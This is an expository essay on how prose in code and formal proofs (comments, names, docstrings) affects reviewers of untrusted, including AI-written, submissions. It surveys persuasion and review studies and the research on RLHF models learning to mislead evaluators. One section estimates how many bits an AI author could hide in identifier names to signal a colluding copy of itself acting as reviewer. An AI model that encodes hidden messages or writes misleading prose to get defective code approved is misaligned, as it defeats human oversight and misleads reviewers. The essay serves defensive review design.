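# Comments, names and other prose in code and formal proofs: limiting their influence on human reviewers

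## The review task and why prose survives in code and proofs

Code review means having someone other than the author read a program, or a change to one, before anyone relies on it. Engineers also review specifications, which state exactly what a program must do, and mathematicians review proofs written for a computer to check. Programs, specifications and proofs like these are *formal artifacts*, which means that the language they are written in, which a machine runs or checks, fixes their meaning. They also contain much text that the machine ignores. For example, the computer does the same thing whether a programmer calls a variable `is_signed` or `x7`, and whether the comment above it is true, out of date or false.

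The *natural-language channel* is any part of a formal artifact, or of the text delivered with it, that its author can word freely without changing what the machine runs or checks. The term comes from research on ordinary software. *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) divided source code into an algorithmic channel, which specifies what the computer does, and a natural-language channel, which programmers write for one another. The second channel holds comments, *identifiers* (the names an author chooses for variables, functions, types, files, lemmas and definitions) and *docstrings* (prose descriptions attached to a function, class, module or theorem).

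A reviewer compares the artifact with the *intent*, which is what the person who requested it wants it to do. *Reviewability* is how accurately and quickly a reviewer can tell a sound artifact from a defective one. Problems arise when the artifact comes from an *untrusted author*, a person or AI system that may gain from a wrong approval. Such an author benefits from a high *false acceptance rate*, the share of defective artifacts that reviewers approve, and controls every word of the natural-language channel.

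### Asking for something a machine can check

Suppose someone wants to know whether a login system is secure. An AI system could write an essay arguing that it is, but readers may not be good at resisting a persuasive essay. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations, that compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and they raised more than three times as much in real donations as the canvassers did. None of the experiments concerned software, so the size of the effect tells us little about code review, but the source of the advantage is more relevant. It came largely from producing a lot of information quickly, and after coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI system limited to human speed and message length. Limiting what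 a system may output therefore seems to reduce its power to persuade the reader.

An earlier paper, *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), discusses "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, and mentions restricting them to "yes" or "no" as one way to keep them from manipulating the user. Such answers leave very little room for manipulation, but they also limit how much the AI can help. Code, tests and formal proofs can carry more information, and the recipient can run the code or put the proof through a checker, which rejects a false proof however well its author writes.

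The idea that a recipient could run a checker and read nothing dates from the 1990s. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed *proof-carrying code* as a way for an operating system to safely run programs from strangers. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and whoever supplies a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) set out the theory. The policy lists the operations a program may perform and under what conditions, and includes an interface made of *contracts*, which are machine-checkable conditions on a function's inputs (preconditions) or results (postconditions). A mechanical procedure turns the program and the policy into a single logical formula. If that formula is provable, the program is safe by the policy's standard.

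The supplier has to find the proof, which can be slow and may need human help. The recipient recomputes the formula from the program that arrived and checks the proof against it, which is quick. If someone alters the program or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe. The recipient has to trust the checker and the policy, but the result doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty or eloquence. Necula's paper prints an assembly routine with a comment on nearly every line ("Load head", "Load tail"). These comments are for people reading the paper, and the checker doesn't use them. Proof assistants, the programs in which people write formal proofs, divide the work in a similar way, with a small internal program called the *kernel* determining whether a proof is valid.

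Several authors have since proposed the same arrangement for AI. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro would require even inscrutable AI systems to supply safety proofs for the actions they recommend, because one can validate a proof without knowing the aims of the system that produced it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) relates the proof to a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, and allows for weaker results, such as a proven bound on the probability of failure, where a full proof cannot be obtained. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), an AI agent attaches a short certificate to an action, and a verifier checks it against an agreed policy without repeating the agent's computation or seeing all of its private data.

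*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives two reasons to doubt that machine-checkable proofs are a general defence when using the output of a possibly malign system. People know how to formally verify almost nothing that they want from a powerful AI system, and any checking mechanism probably has weak points, "especially if the outputs are ever shown to a human." The first reason has less force for software and mathematics, where checkers exist, but the second applies there in full, because people still look at the outputs.

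### Why people still read

Necula's main example shows why reviewers still look at code that comes with a proof. The function adds up the integers in a list, but the postcondition in the safety policy requires only that the result be an integer. A routine that returned 0 for every list could carry an equally valid proof. This isn't a defect in proof-carrying code, which exists to stop foreign programs from damaging their host, but a recipient who wanted a sum can't tell from the proof whether the function computes one.

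A reviewer could demand a stronger postcondition, but then somebody has to judge whether that postcondition is right. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the function could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], dropping every number that repeats. Either reading makes a valid specification, and a verifier will pass a program written to the wrong one. The right choice depends on what the user meant, and Lahiri concludes that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

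Reviewers can miss flaws in a specification even when they read it carefully. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for a function that returns the elements two arrays have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both arrays and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns the empty list satisfies it, because it doesn't require the common elements to be *in* the result. An automated test of the specification exposed the flaw.

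*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) gives a reason why software cannot take over the whole judgement, at least from the user's description and the specification alone. If the specification leaves out something the user wanted, the description probably leaves it out too, since otherwise the specification would have included it. Software can still make the judgement easier for the user, who remains the one making it. TiCoder, a research system that Lahiri also describes, finds inputs for which candidate programs give different outputs and prompts the user to say which outputs are right. In a small study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it.

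### What prose does to the reader

Much of what a human reviewer reads in code or a formal proof is prose. This prose can affect the verdict in three ways, which need different remedies.

Names and comments can give readers information that is hard or impossible to get from the code alone. As Casalnuovo and colleagues point out, reading the word `quicksort` is much easier than stepping through the sorting algorithm. Comments can also hold facts that appear nowhere in the code. Louis and Barr (2018), in *Deep Learning to Detect Redundant Method Comments*, quote a method from an Amazon software kit that only returns a stored number, the minimum size for the parts of an upload. According to the comment, setting the number too low slows transfers down. Nobody could learn that from the method itself, or learn from code why its author chose one design over another. This information does not necessarily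 help reviewers catch errors. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found no overall gain in accuracy from comments when programmers judged postconditions.

Prose can also mislead by mistake, as when someone changes a function without updating its comment or name. Readers who rely on such cues to avoid working through every statement will then guess wrong. Louis and Barr suggest that even an accurate comment can mislead if it merely restates a method's name, because it can trick a programmer into thinking the code is well explained. Since nobody is trying to hide an honest mistake, a mismatch between the words and the code is a clue that something is wrong, and Casalnuovo and colleagues recommend looking for such mismatches to find bugs. They cite AsDroid, a tool that found malicious behaviour in Android apps more efficiently by comparing the apps'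 interface text with what they did.

Finally, prose can mislead because it was selected for approval, even if nobody meant to deceive. If an author resubmits until something passes, or a training procedure keeps whatever evaluators liked, wording that makes evaluators less careful survives along with wording that helps them. Selection also removes the mismatches between prose and code or proof that evaluators notice, so reviewers looking for bugs can rely less on such mismatches where they would matter most.

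The best-known experiment on this kind of selection is disputed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly. In the programming part, the model was instead rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, as a stand-in for human ratings. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. They approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often after its training than before, although correctness had barely improved. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and their false acceptance rate rose by 18.3 points. The programs had also become less readable.

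Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The code cut off roughly a third of the programming prompts and capped the model's answers at a length that may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Truncation was worse in the one setting they retrained, questions about long stories, where the model's input rarely included enough of the story to answer the question. With full stories, a newer model and some other fixes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward gaming disappeared. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. The mechanism is therefore plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown. The reward in the programming experiment also took no account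 of comments or names as such, so even the original results are evidence about selection for approval in general, with little bearing on prose.

### A six-line example

A web service gives a token to each user who logs in, and the user's browser presents it with later requests. The service should accept a token only if it carries the service's own signature and is at most an hour (3,600 seconds) old. An untrusted author submits this Python function to do the checking:

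```python
def token_ok(token, now, max_age=3600):
    """Accept only tokens that are signed and unexpired."""
    # Fails closed: any failed check rejects the token.
    is_fresh = 0 <= now - token.issued_at <= max_age
    is_signed = verify_signature(token)
    return is_fresh or is_signed
```

"Fails closed" is security jargon for refusing access whenever a check fails. The last line uses `or` where it needed `and`, so a token that fails one check still gets in if it passes the other.

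| Fresh? | Signed? | Intended result | What `token_ok` does |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | accept | accepts |
| yes | no | reject | **accepts** |
| no | yes | reject | **accepts** |
| no | no | reject | rejects |

The code wrongly accepts two of the four combinations. Accepting a fresh but unsigned token is the worse error, because anyone can make up a token and put the current time on it. Accepting a signed but expired token lets in anyone who has obtained an old one. Casual testing may well miss both errors. A reviewer who tries one good token and one piece of garbage gets the right result each time, and evaluators in a pilot by Wen and colleagues wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

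The docstring and the comment both describe what the function should do, not what it does. An honest programmer who typed the wrong word on the last line would have left the same text, so a reviewer cannot use it to tell a mistake from sabotage. Both also appear before any logic, so a hurried reviewer may be reassured by them and stop reading there.

Removing the text can also hurt the review, because in these six lines only the docstring and the comment record that a token must pass *both* checks. If they were deleted and the names replaced with meaningless ones, the last line would become something like `return a or b`, which is ordinary code. A reviewer could work through all four combinations, learn exactly when the function accepts a token, and have no reason to object unless they knew the intent from another source.

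Someone preparing `token_ok` for review has several options. *Stripping* deletes comments and docstrings without changing the program's behaviour. *Neutral renaming* replaces the author's identifiers with meaningless placeholders. In *regeneration*, a *trusted model* writes new names and comments from the stripped code. This is often a weaker model that the reviewer relies on not to mislead on purpose. A fourth option is to turn the docstring into a contract and have a machine compare it with the code. For all of these, the question is whether the reviewer can still notice that `or` should have been `and` once the author's prose is gone.

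## Listing the places where an author can put prose

The docstring and the comment in `token_ok` are easy to find, but the names are easier to overlook. A real submission would also include tests, log messages and a description of the change, all in the author's words. The table lists the places that a *preparer*, whoever readies an artifact for review, needs to check. For a proof, "behaviour" means what the kernel accepts as proved.

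| Where | Place | Does the machine ignore the wording? | Can a preparer change it without changing behaviour? | What a reviewer uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Comments | Yes, except for instructions to tools | Yes, with the same exception | Reasons, warnings, units |
| Code | Docstrings | Mostly, though some programs read their own | Usually | What a function should do |
| Code | Local variable names | Yes | Yes, if every use changes too | The role of each value |
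| Code | Public function and type names | Yes, but other code refers to them | Only if that other code changes too | What callers can expect |
| Code | File names | No, tools find files by name | Only together with every reference | Where to look |
| Code | String literals (text the program handles as data) | No | Often not | What the program compares, stores or sends |
| Code | Error and log messages | Mostly, it just prints them | The output changes, the rest usually doesn't | Which failures the author expected |
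| Code | Test names | Mostly, though some tools select tests by name | Usually | Which cases the tests cover |
| Code | Assertion messages | Yes, until the assertion fails | Only the failure output changes | What a check is for |
| Change | Commit messages | Yes, apart from some release tools | Yes | What changed and why |
| Change | Pull-request descriptions | Yes | Yes | Scope, reasons, testing done |
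| Proof | Theorem and lemma names | Yes, but other proofs refer to them | Yes, if the references change too | Which result this is |
| Proof | Labels of intermediate steps | Yes | Yes, if every use changes too | Following the argument |
| Proof | Docstrings | Yes | Yes | The claim in ordinary language |
| Proof | Custom notation | No, it expands the notation into a formal expression | Yes, if the expansion stays the same | Reading the statements |
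| Proof | Division into lemmas | No, it checks each lemma | Yes, the final theorem can stay the same | The plan of the argument |

A preparer can't always delete error and log messages safely. Suppose `token_ok` wrote "rejected: bad signature" to a log. The computer would write those words whether or not they were true, so the author could use them to mislead a reviewer. But the company might run a monitoring program that searches the log for "bad signature", and deleting the message would break that program. Deleting any string that another program might read carries the same risk.

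Public names are awkward for a different reason, because they describe code that isn't on the page. `token_ok` calls `verify_signature`, and a reviewer who reads only these six lines has to trust that it verifies signatures. If the same author wrote both functions, `verify_signature` could return `True` for everything. Notation and definitions create a similar risk in proofs, since a familiar symbol can have an unfamiliar meaning.

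Reviewers can't just skip this text. In *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues describe identifiers and comments as readers' two main sources of information about a program's subject matter. When a function has no comments, readers depend almost entirely on the names.

### How much of a program is names and comments

Deissenboeck and Pizka (2006), in *Concise and consistent naming*, counted the tokens in Eclipse, a programming tool with about 2.7 million lines of Java. Tokens are the units of a programming language's grammar, such as names, numbers, operators and brackets. Identifiers made up 33.0% of the 11.8 million tokens and, because they averaged 9.2 characters each, 71.5% of the characters. Literals, the numbers and strings written directly into the code, made up 3.0% of the characters.

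That count leaves out comments and whitespace, so identifiers must take up a smaller share of the complete files. The Shape of Code blog post *Identifier names chosen to hold the same information* (2026) cites a study of C programs in which identifiers made up about 40% of the non-whitespace characters and comments 31% of the characters in the main source files. Both identifier counts include every repetition of a name, and library names that the author didn't choose. They show how much of a reviewer's reading consists of names, but overstate how many choices the author made.

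`token_ok` has 225 visible characters. Names account for 102, and the docstring and comment for 91. The other 32 are keywords, numbers and punctuation, including the two characters of the mistaken `or`.

The largest study of comments in ordinary software, Arafati and Riehle's *The Comment Density of Open Source Software Code* (2009), analysed 5,229 active open-source projects, using data up to the end of 2007. On average, comments made up about 19% of a project's comment and code lines, with a median of 16.7% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. This share did not depend on project size, but it was higher in small changes, at about 25% for changes of up to 100 lines of code. Reviewers often look at small changes, so they may see more comments than the project-wide figure suggests. The study counts an automatically generated stub the same as a careful explanation, so it doesn't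 measure how informative the comments are.

The density of comments also varies with who writes the code and in what language. *Understanding Source Code Comments at Large-Scale* (He, 2019) compared 150 projects in five programming languages and found noticeable differences, which may come from the language or from the project's purpose. AI systems vary even more. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of tokens inside comments in 88 language models' answers to programming problems. The share was above 20% for 45.5% of the models. Tokens are words or pieces of words, so these figures aren't comparable with shares of lines.

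Among the 16 models that solved at least 80% of the problems, the comment rate ran from 0.1% to 71.4%. The models at the two extremes, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored almost the same, 81.0% and 81.5%. A reviewer therefore shouldn't judge the quality of code by how many comments it has. The amount of prose a preparer must handle will depend heavily on which model wrote the program.

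### How differently people name the same thing

Programmers rarely choose the same names, so an author has room to influence a reader through the choice of names. In *How Developers Choose Names*, Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues described programming situations, such as an elevator or a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, to 234 students and professional developers and asked them to name the variables, constants, data structures and functions involved. The researchers treated names as the same if they differed only in capitalisation or by an obvious misspelling.

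They then estimated the probability that two people would pick the same name. If a fraction *p* of the answers used a particular name, the chance that two independent people both choose it is *p*², and the sum of these squares over all names is the chance of any match. Across 47 versions of the questions, the chance of a match ranged from about 2.5% to 64.6%, with a median of 6.9%. People agreed most on the name of the data structure for the maze, where 28 of 35 respondents to the Hebrew version gave the same answer.

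The wording of the request affected the names people chose. Most participants were native Hebrew speakers who also knew English, so the researchers could describe a situation in Hebrew and ask for English names. When an English description of a credit-card scheme used the word "benefit", almost everyone put "benefit" in their names. People who read the Hebrew version also wrote "treat", "gift", "bonus" or the Hebrew word itself, "pinuk". A name that repeats a word from the request is therefore poor evidence that the code does what the request asked for, because an author can copy the word `signed` from the instructions into code that doesn't check any signatures.

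*Shape of Code* reprints the names people chose for one variable, the state of the elevator's doors. The most popular were `door_state` (22 people), `is_door_open` (14) and `is_open` (12), but six people chose names such as `is_closed`, for which "true" means the doors are closed. All of these names are reasonable, and a reviewer who forgets which one the author chose will reverse the meaning of every later test.

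Participants mostly understood the names they were given but didn't always agree on the details. Asked about a function called `pay(hours, rate)` in a factory, 49 thought it calculated the amount owed and 36 thought it transferred the money. An author who wanted to hide a transfer could choose this name without writing anything false.

### Counting the choices in `token_ok`

The author of `token_ok` chose six names: `token_ok`, `token`, `now`, `max_age`, `is_fresh` and `is_signed`. (`issued_at` and `verify_signature` come from elsewhere.) Suppose that each could have been any of 16 plausible names. For `is_signed`, these might include `signed`, `sig_ok` and `has_valid_signature`. Picking one option out of 16 conveys log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information, so the six names together can carry

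6 × 4 = 24 bits.

There are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, versions of the function that do the same thing and differ only in these names. An author who has agreed on a code with someone in advance could send a message by choosing a particular version, such as any three characters of text at eight bits each. A human reviewer would see six unremarkable names. The recipient might be another copy of the AI system that wrote the function, working as an automated reviewer.

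The figure of 16 is a guess, but the naming experiment supports it fairly well. If people picked at random from 16 equally popular names, two of them would agree 6.25% of the time, which is close to the median of 6.9% that Feitelson and colleagues found. Their lowest and highest rates of agreement correspond to about 40 and 1.5 equally popular names, so six names could carry from about 4 to 32 bits.

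The estimate of 24 bits may be too high for names that don't look odd. *Shape of Code* objects that participants in the experiment named one thing at a time, whereas the names in a real program share a context and tend to follow a pattern. Once an author has written `is_fresh`, `is_signed` is more natural than `signatureValid`. The post also predicts that a language model will name things more consistently than a group of developers would, which would make a model's unusual choices easier to spot. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the docstring and the comment, and an author can reword a sentence in many ways.

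The number of bits measures how much an author could *hide* in the names, but it is a poor guide to how much the author could *persuade*. Swapping `is_signed` for `sig_ok` uses some of the 24 bits and would probably not change anyone's verdict. Now suppose that the author has to choose between two docstrings:

- "Accept only tokens that are signed and unexpired."
- "Accept any token that is signed or unexpired."

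This choice carries one bit of information. The first sentence is false and might get the function approved. The second describes what the code does, and a reviewer who knows the function's intended behavior would reject it on reading that sentence.

Pan and colleagues found a similar contrast, though their readers were language models writing code, not people reviewing it. They had weaker models solve problems with the help of comments that a stronger model had written at the top of a correct solution to the same problem. One weaker model, Qwen3-8B, solved 70.8% of the problems on its first attempt with these comments and 53.6% without them. The researchers then had another model introduce one error into each block of comments, such as the wrong algorithm or one wrong step, while keeping its length and tone. Qwen3-8B's score fell to 48.2%, and the three other models they tested also lost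 most or all of the benefit. Rewording the comments did not cause this loss as long as the task-specific information remained. A small factual error can therefore undo all of a comment's value, even though a paraphrase that changes nearly every word, and so uses many bits, can leave the reader unaffected.

A preparer worried about hidden messages should therefore reduce the number of free choices, wherever they are. One worried about persuasion should start with text that makes a claim about what the code does, even if it is short. For `token_ok`, that means dealing with the docstring before considering whether to rename `now` to `current_time`.

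### What remains without the prose

Stripping and neutral renaming leave the author's other choices in place. In `token_ok`, the freshness test comes before the signature test, but if `verify_signature` has no side effects, the two lines could go in either order. The author could write the literal `3600` as `60 * 60`, put each test in its own function, or replace the last line with an `if` statement. The author could also encode a message in the spaces and blank lines.

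Spacing is the easiest of these to deal with, because programmers already have *formatters*, tools that rewrite code in a standard layout. Go comes with one called gofmt, which sets indentation, spacing and the alignment of neighbouring lines but keeps many of the author's line breaks. C programmers use tools such as clang-format and GNU indent, which unify most features of the layout, according to Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022) in *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*. Formatters don't choose new names, check whether comments are true or reorganise the program's logic.

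Research on *authorship attribution*, which tries to work out who wrote a program from its style, gives some idea of how much is left. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) used entries to Google Code Jam, a competition in which everyone solves the same problems, so that differences between programs would reflect their authors more than their purpose. After learning each person's style from sample programs, the software identified who wrote a new program from among 250 candidates with up to 98% accuracy.

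Layout contributed little to this result: only 1% of the 928 most useful features were layout features. In a test with 62 programmers, accuracy was 97.7% with every kind of feature and 96.1% with only those from the syntax tree, which represents how the parts of a program nest. The tree omits comments and spacing but includes names, so the test shows that an author's style survives stripping comments and reformatting, but not that it survives renaming.

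Horlboge and colleagues tested renaming together with other changes to the code. They collected solutions to eight problems by 30 programmers writing in C, removed the comments and reformatted the code with clang-format. Two attribution methods, trained on seven of the problems and tested on the eighth, still identified the right author 69% and 75% of the time, when guessing would have been right about 3% of the time. They then applied 13 further rules, which replaced the names of variables and functions, reduced the variety of data types and simplified the control structures. Accuracy fell to 20% and 15%.

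Accuracy rose again, to about 53% for both methods, once the researchers included rewritten programs in the training. That figure probably overstates how much identifying information survived the rewriting, because half of the test programs were unaltered originals. In a cleaner test, the researchers trained and tested both methods only on programs scrambled by Tigress, a tool that deliberately makes code incomprehensible. The methods still identified 25% and 12% of the authors.

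Programs written by AI show a similar pattern. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 programs from 20 language models and trained classifiers to tell which of five to twenty candidate models had written each one. They report 91% accuracy on code without comments, whitespace or formatting, and 93% on code whose identifiers had been shortened by a tool. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2015) reported that style can remain detectable even after a program is compiled into machine instructions, which removes variable names.

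Attribution works less well outside experiments like these. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) notes that accuracy drops sharply in real repositories, and that edits that preserve a program's meaning can defeat the classifiers. All of these studies measure habits that authors reveal unintentionally. They show that free choices remain after the prose is removed. An author could use those choices to send a message, but the studies don't show anyone doing so, or that a reviewer can be persuaded to approve a bug by the order of two lines.

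No tool can remove every such choice from every program. Horlboge and colleagues proved this for anonymity. To hide an author from any possible attribution method, a tool would have to turn all programs with the same behaviour into the same text, because any remaining difference could identify the author. Comparing the tool's output for two programs would then show whether they behave identically, which no algorithm can decide in general. The same argument rules out a tool that leaves no room for hidden messages.

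This can be done for small pieces of logic. The four-row table of outcomes for `token_ok` is the same for every function that combines the two tests with `or`, whatever its author called them. For larger programs, a preparer has to stop short of that, and readability matters more than anonymity. Tigress hid the authors' identities better than the 13 rules did, but a reviewer could hardly find a misplaced `or` in its output.

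## How far prose sways the people who review code

A preparer who has found all the prose in a submission must still decide how much effort to spend on it. That depends on how often prose changes a reviewer's verdict, and above all on how often it gets defective code approved. Several groups of researchers have changed the comments on a piece of code without changing the code itself, and recorded how programmers reacted. Most asked how much the programmers trusted the code rather than whether they judged it correctly, which is what matters in a review.

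### Programmers judging postconditions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, by Zhanna Kaufman and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to a real review. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a docstring and an LLM-generated postcondition. Participants had to assume that the function was right and decide whether the postcondition described its behaviour accurately. Most postconditions came with an explanatory comment, and the researchers varied how well the comment matched the postcondition.

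One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. These are two of the postconditions for it, with the variables renamed:

```python
# Postcondition A
assert all(x in a and x in b for x in result) and result == sorted(set(result))

# Postcondition B
assert result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

A is correct by the study's definition, meaning it never raises an error when the function returns the right answer. B looks just as plausible, but it keeps any repeats from the list `a`. If `a` is [1, 1, 2] and `b` is [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but B compares it with [1, 1] and raises an error. About 92% of the participants who saw A recognised it as correct, while only 10% of those who saw B recognised that it was wrong. This was the widest gap for any function in the study.

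Over all 26 functions, participants recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones. They accepted the other 51% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. The odds of a right judgement (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 2.94 times as high for correct postconditions as for incorrect ones. Some functions showed the opposite pattern. For one that matches parentheses, 82.4% of participants recognised the incorrect postcondition, but only 18.2% recognised the correct one.

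Suppose that 10 of every 100 submissions are defective. Reviewers with the same error rates as these participants would approve about 67 of the 90 sound submissions and 5 of the 10 defective ones. About 7% of the approved submissions would then be defective, compared with 10% without review.

The participants did not realize how badly they were doing. Their average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the postcondition was correct or whether they judged it correctly. About two-thirds were professional developers, but the researchers found no sign that experience with programming, Python or assertions made participants more accurate.

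Even the 73.9% slightly overstates how well participants did, because a "correct" postcondition in this study could still miss serious bugs. A function that always returned an empty list would satisfy postcondition A, just as it satisfied the Dafny specification that Lahiri's experts labelled "strong". Participants separately rated how completely each postcondition captured the function's behaviour. For the correct postconditions, these ratings correlated only weakly with an independent measure of how many bugs each one could catch (a rank correlation of 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

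### Which comments did harm

The researchers prepared four kinds of comment for every postcondition and also showed it without a comment. The examples in the table describe postcondition A, but the times are estimated averages over all the functions.

| Comment | Compared with the postcondition | Example | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 94 s |
| Exact | Makes the same demands | Every element of the result is in both lists, and the result is sorted and has no repeats | 115 s |
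| Incomplete | Leaves out a demand | Doesn't mention repeats | 112 s |
| Overstated | Adds a demand | Adds that each element occurs only once in each list | 110 s |
| Wrong | Adds one demand and leaves out others | Promises every common element, but doesn't mention sorting or repeats | 105 s |

Even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy over no comment, although participants spent about 20 seconds longer on postconditions that had them. Before collecting the data, the researchers had registered a prediction that comments would help.

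Incomplete comments did the clearest harm. The odds of a correct judgement were 0.58 times as high with an incomplete comment as with an exact one (p = 0.037). Yet participants were more confident with an incomplete comment than with none (4.25 against 3.99, p = 0.005). Their accuracy also looked lower than with no comment (54.3% against 62.7%), but the researchers present this difference only as anecdotal.

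The paper reports no similar drop for overstated or wrong comments. This may be because a reader can catch a false statement by comparing it with the code, whereas an omission leaves nothing to compare. If so, this is a problem for preparers, because an incomplete comment may contain nothing false. The docstring of `token_ok` is overstated because it says a token must be both signed and unexpired, while the code accepts a token that is either. The docstring "Checks the token's signature and age" would be true of the defective function, so a fact-checker would have to leave it unchanged.

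These results need some caution. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, and a p-value of 0.037 would not be significant after the standard correction for even two. The effect on confidence is more reliable. The sample was also small. After dropping rushed answers, the researchers had 719 judgements, or about 140 for each comment condition, so the 8-point gap between incomplete comments and no comments could easily be due to chance. Only about half of the judgements in each condition concerned incorrect postconditions, so the researchers could have missed a ten-point rise in the false acceptance rate caused by a comment.

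It is also unclear whether the comments persuaded people or merely confused them. The reported accuracy combines results for correct and incorrect postconditions, and the researchers found no sign that comments affected the two differently. If this holds for incomplete comments, they made people less likely to approve correct postconditions as well as more likely to approve incorrect ones, and an untrusted author wants only the second effect.

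The functions came from a standard set of small Python exercises, and a single assertion can capture most of what each one does. The researchers expect people to do worse on more complex code, but they didn't test this. Two old models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, wrote the comments and postconditions. More importantly, the comments weren't written to win approval, and every participant had a human-written docstring and a function they could assume was correct, while a reviewer of an untrusted submission may have neither.

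### Reading the English first

To find out how people reached their verdicts, the researchers asked another ten programmers to think aloud while judging five postconditions each, three of them incorrect. In 31 of the 50 cases, the programmer began with the docstring or comment, formed an expectation from it, and then checked the code against that expectation. The programmer started from the code in only 7 cases.

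Many of them then checked each requirement in the description against a part of the postcondition. This worked well when the two had the same structure. For a function that tests whether numbers are integers, for instance, one participant immediately noticed that the postcondition was missing one of the description's requirements.

A reviewer who checked `token_ok` against its docstring clause by clause would miss the bug. The docstring requires "signed" and "unexpired", and the code has `is_signed` and `is_fresh`, so both requirements seem to be there, but the word that joins them is wrong. Trying a counterexample, such as a fresh token with no signature, would expose the mistake. The programmers in the study used counterexamples in 18 of the 29 cases where they decided that a postcondition was wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a problem and wanted to confirm it. Prose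 that keeps reviewers from suspecting a bug may therefore also keep them from trying the counterexample that would expose it.

Participants relied on intuition in 12 of the 50 cases and got 7 of those wrong, out of 11 errors in total. Ten people are too few to estimate rates precisely. Every postcondition had an exact comment, so the sessions can't show how people would have reasoned without one.

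### Quick judgements and careful ones

The *heuristic-systematic model*, a theory of persuasion from social psychology that Chaiken proposed in 1980, helps to explain these habits. According to the model, people judge a message in two ways. In heuristic processing they use rules of thumb, such as "well-documented code is careful code". In systematic processing they work through the content itself, which takes more effort but is more accurate. People can do both at once, and a quick first impression can determine whether they go on to look closely.

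Alarcon, Walter and colleagues (2020), in *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, stress the model's *sufficiency principle*, which is that people stop examining something once they are as confident as they want to be. In `token_ok`, the docstring, the comment and the two neat variable names may together make a reviewer that confident before they reach the last line.

How much confidence people want probably depends on what they are reviewing. *The Influence of Personality on Code Reuse* (Ryan, Walter and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a programmer may treat unfamiliar code differently when working on a nuclear reactor than on educational software that holds no personal data. Participants in the postcondition experiment received a $12 gift card and lost nothing if they answered wrongly. Reviewers of critical software may be harder to satisfy than those participants, though they may also be busier.

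Response times in that experiment partly fit the model. Participants who correctly rejected a bad postcondition took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97. For good postconditions, the time hardly differed between right and wrong answers. One would expect this if people accept by default and need extra effort to find a reason not to. The times for comments fit less well. If an incomplete comment worked by making people stop early, they should have answered faster with it, but they took about 17 seconds longer. They must have spent some of that time reading the comment, which made them more confident but not more accurate.

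### Comments and trust in code

Before running experiments on code, Alarcon and another group of colleagues used interviews to identify what makes programmers trust it. Ryan and colleagues summarise the three factors that Alarcon's group found: the code's reputation, how easily a reader can see what it does, and how well it performs. Prose can affect the first two without changing how well the code performs.

 

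*Application of the heuristic-systematic model to computer code trustworthiness* (2017) reports an early test in which professional programmers assessed code that compiled and worked but varied in readability, organisation and stated source. According to a later summary by Alarcon and colleagues, programmers trusted code less, and gave up on it sooner, when it was hard to read and came from a less reputable source. When code was badly organised but came from a reputable source, they spent longer on it and still found it trustworthy.

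In *The influence of commenting validity, placement, and style on perceptions of computer code trustworthiness*, Alarcon, Gamble and colleagues (2018) changed only the comments in working code. The changes lowered programmers' trust in the code and their willingness to reuse it, and affected how long they spent reviewing it.

So comments can change a reader's opinion of code even when the code stays the same. But the experiment shows only that bad comments lower readers' opinion of good code, while an untrusted author wants good comments to raise their opinion of bad code. The first effect doesn't imply the second, because a reader may treat a sloppy comment as a warning without treating a tidy one as a guarantee. The code also had no errors, so the study couldn't measure how often readers accept faulty code.

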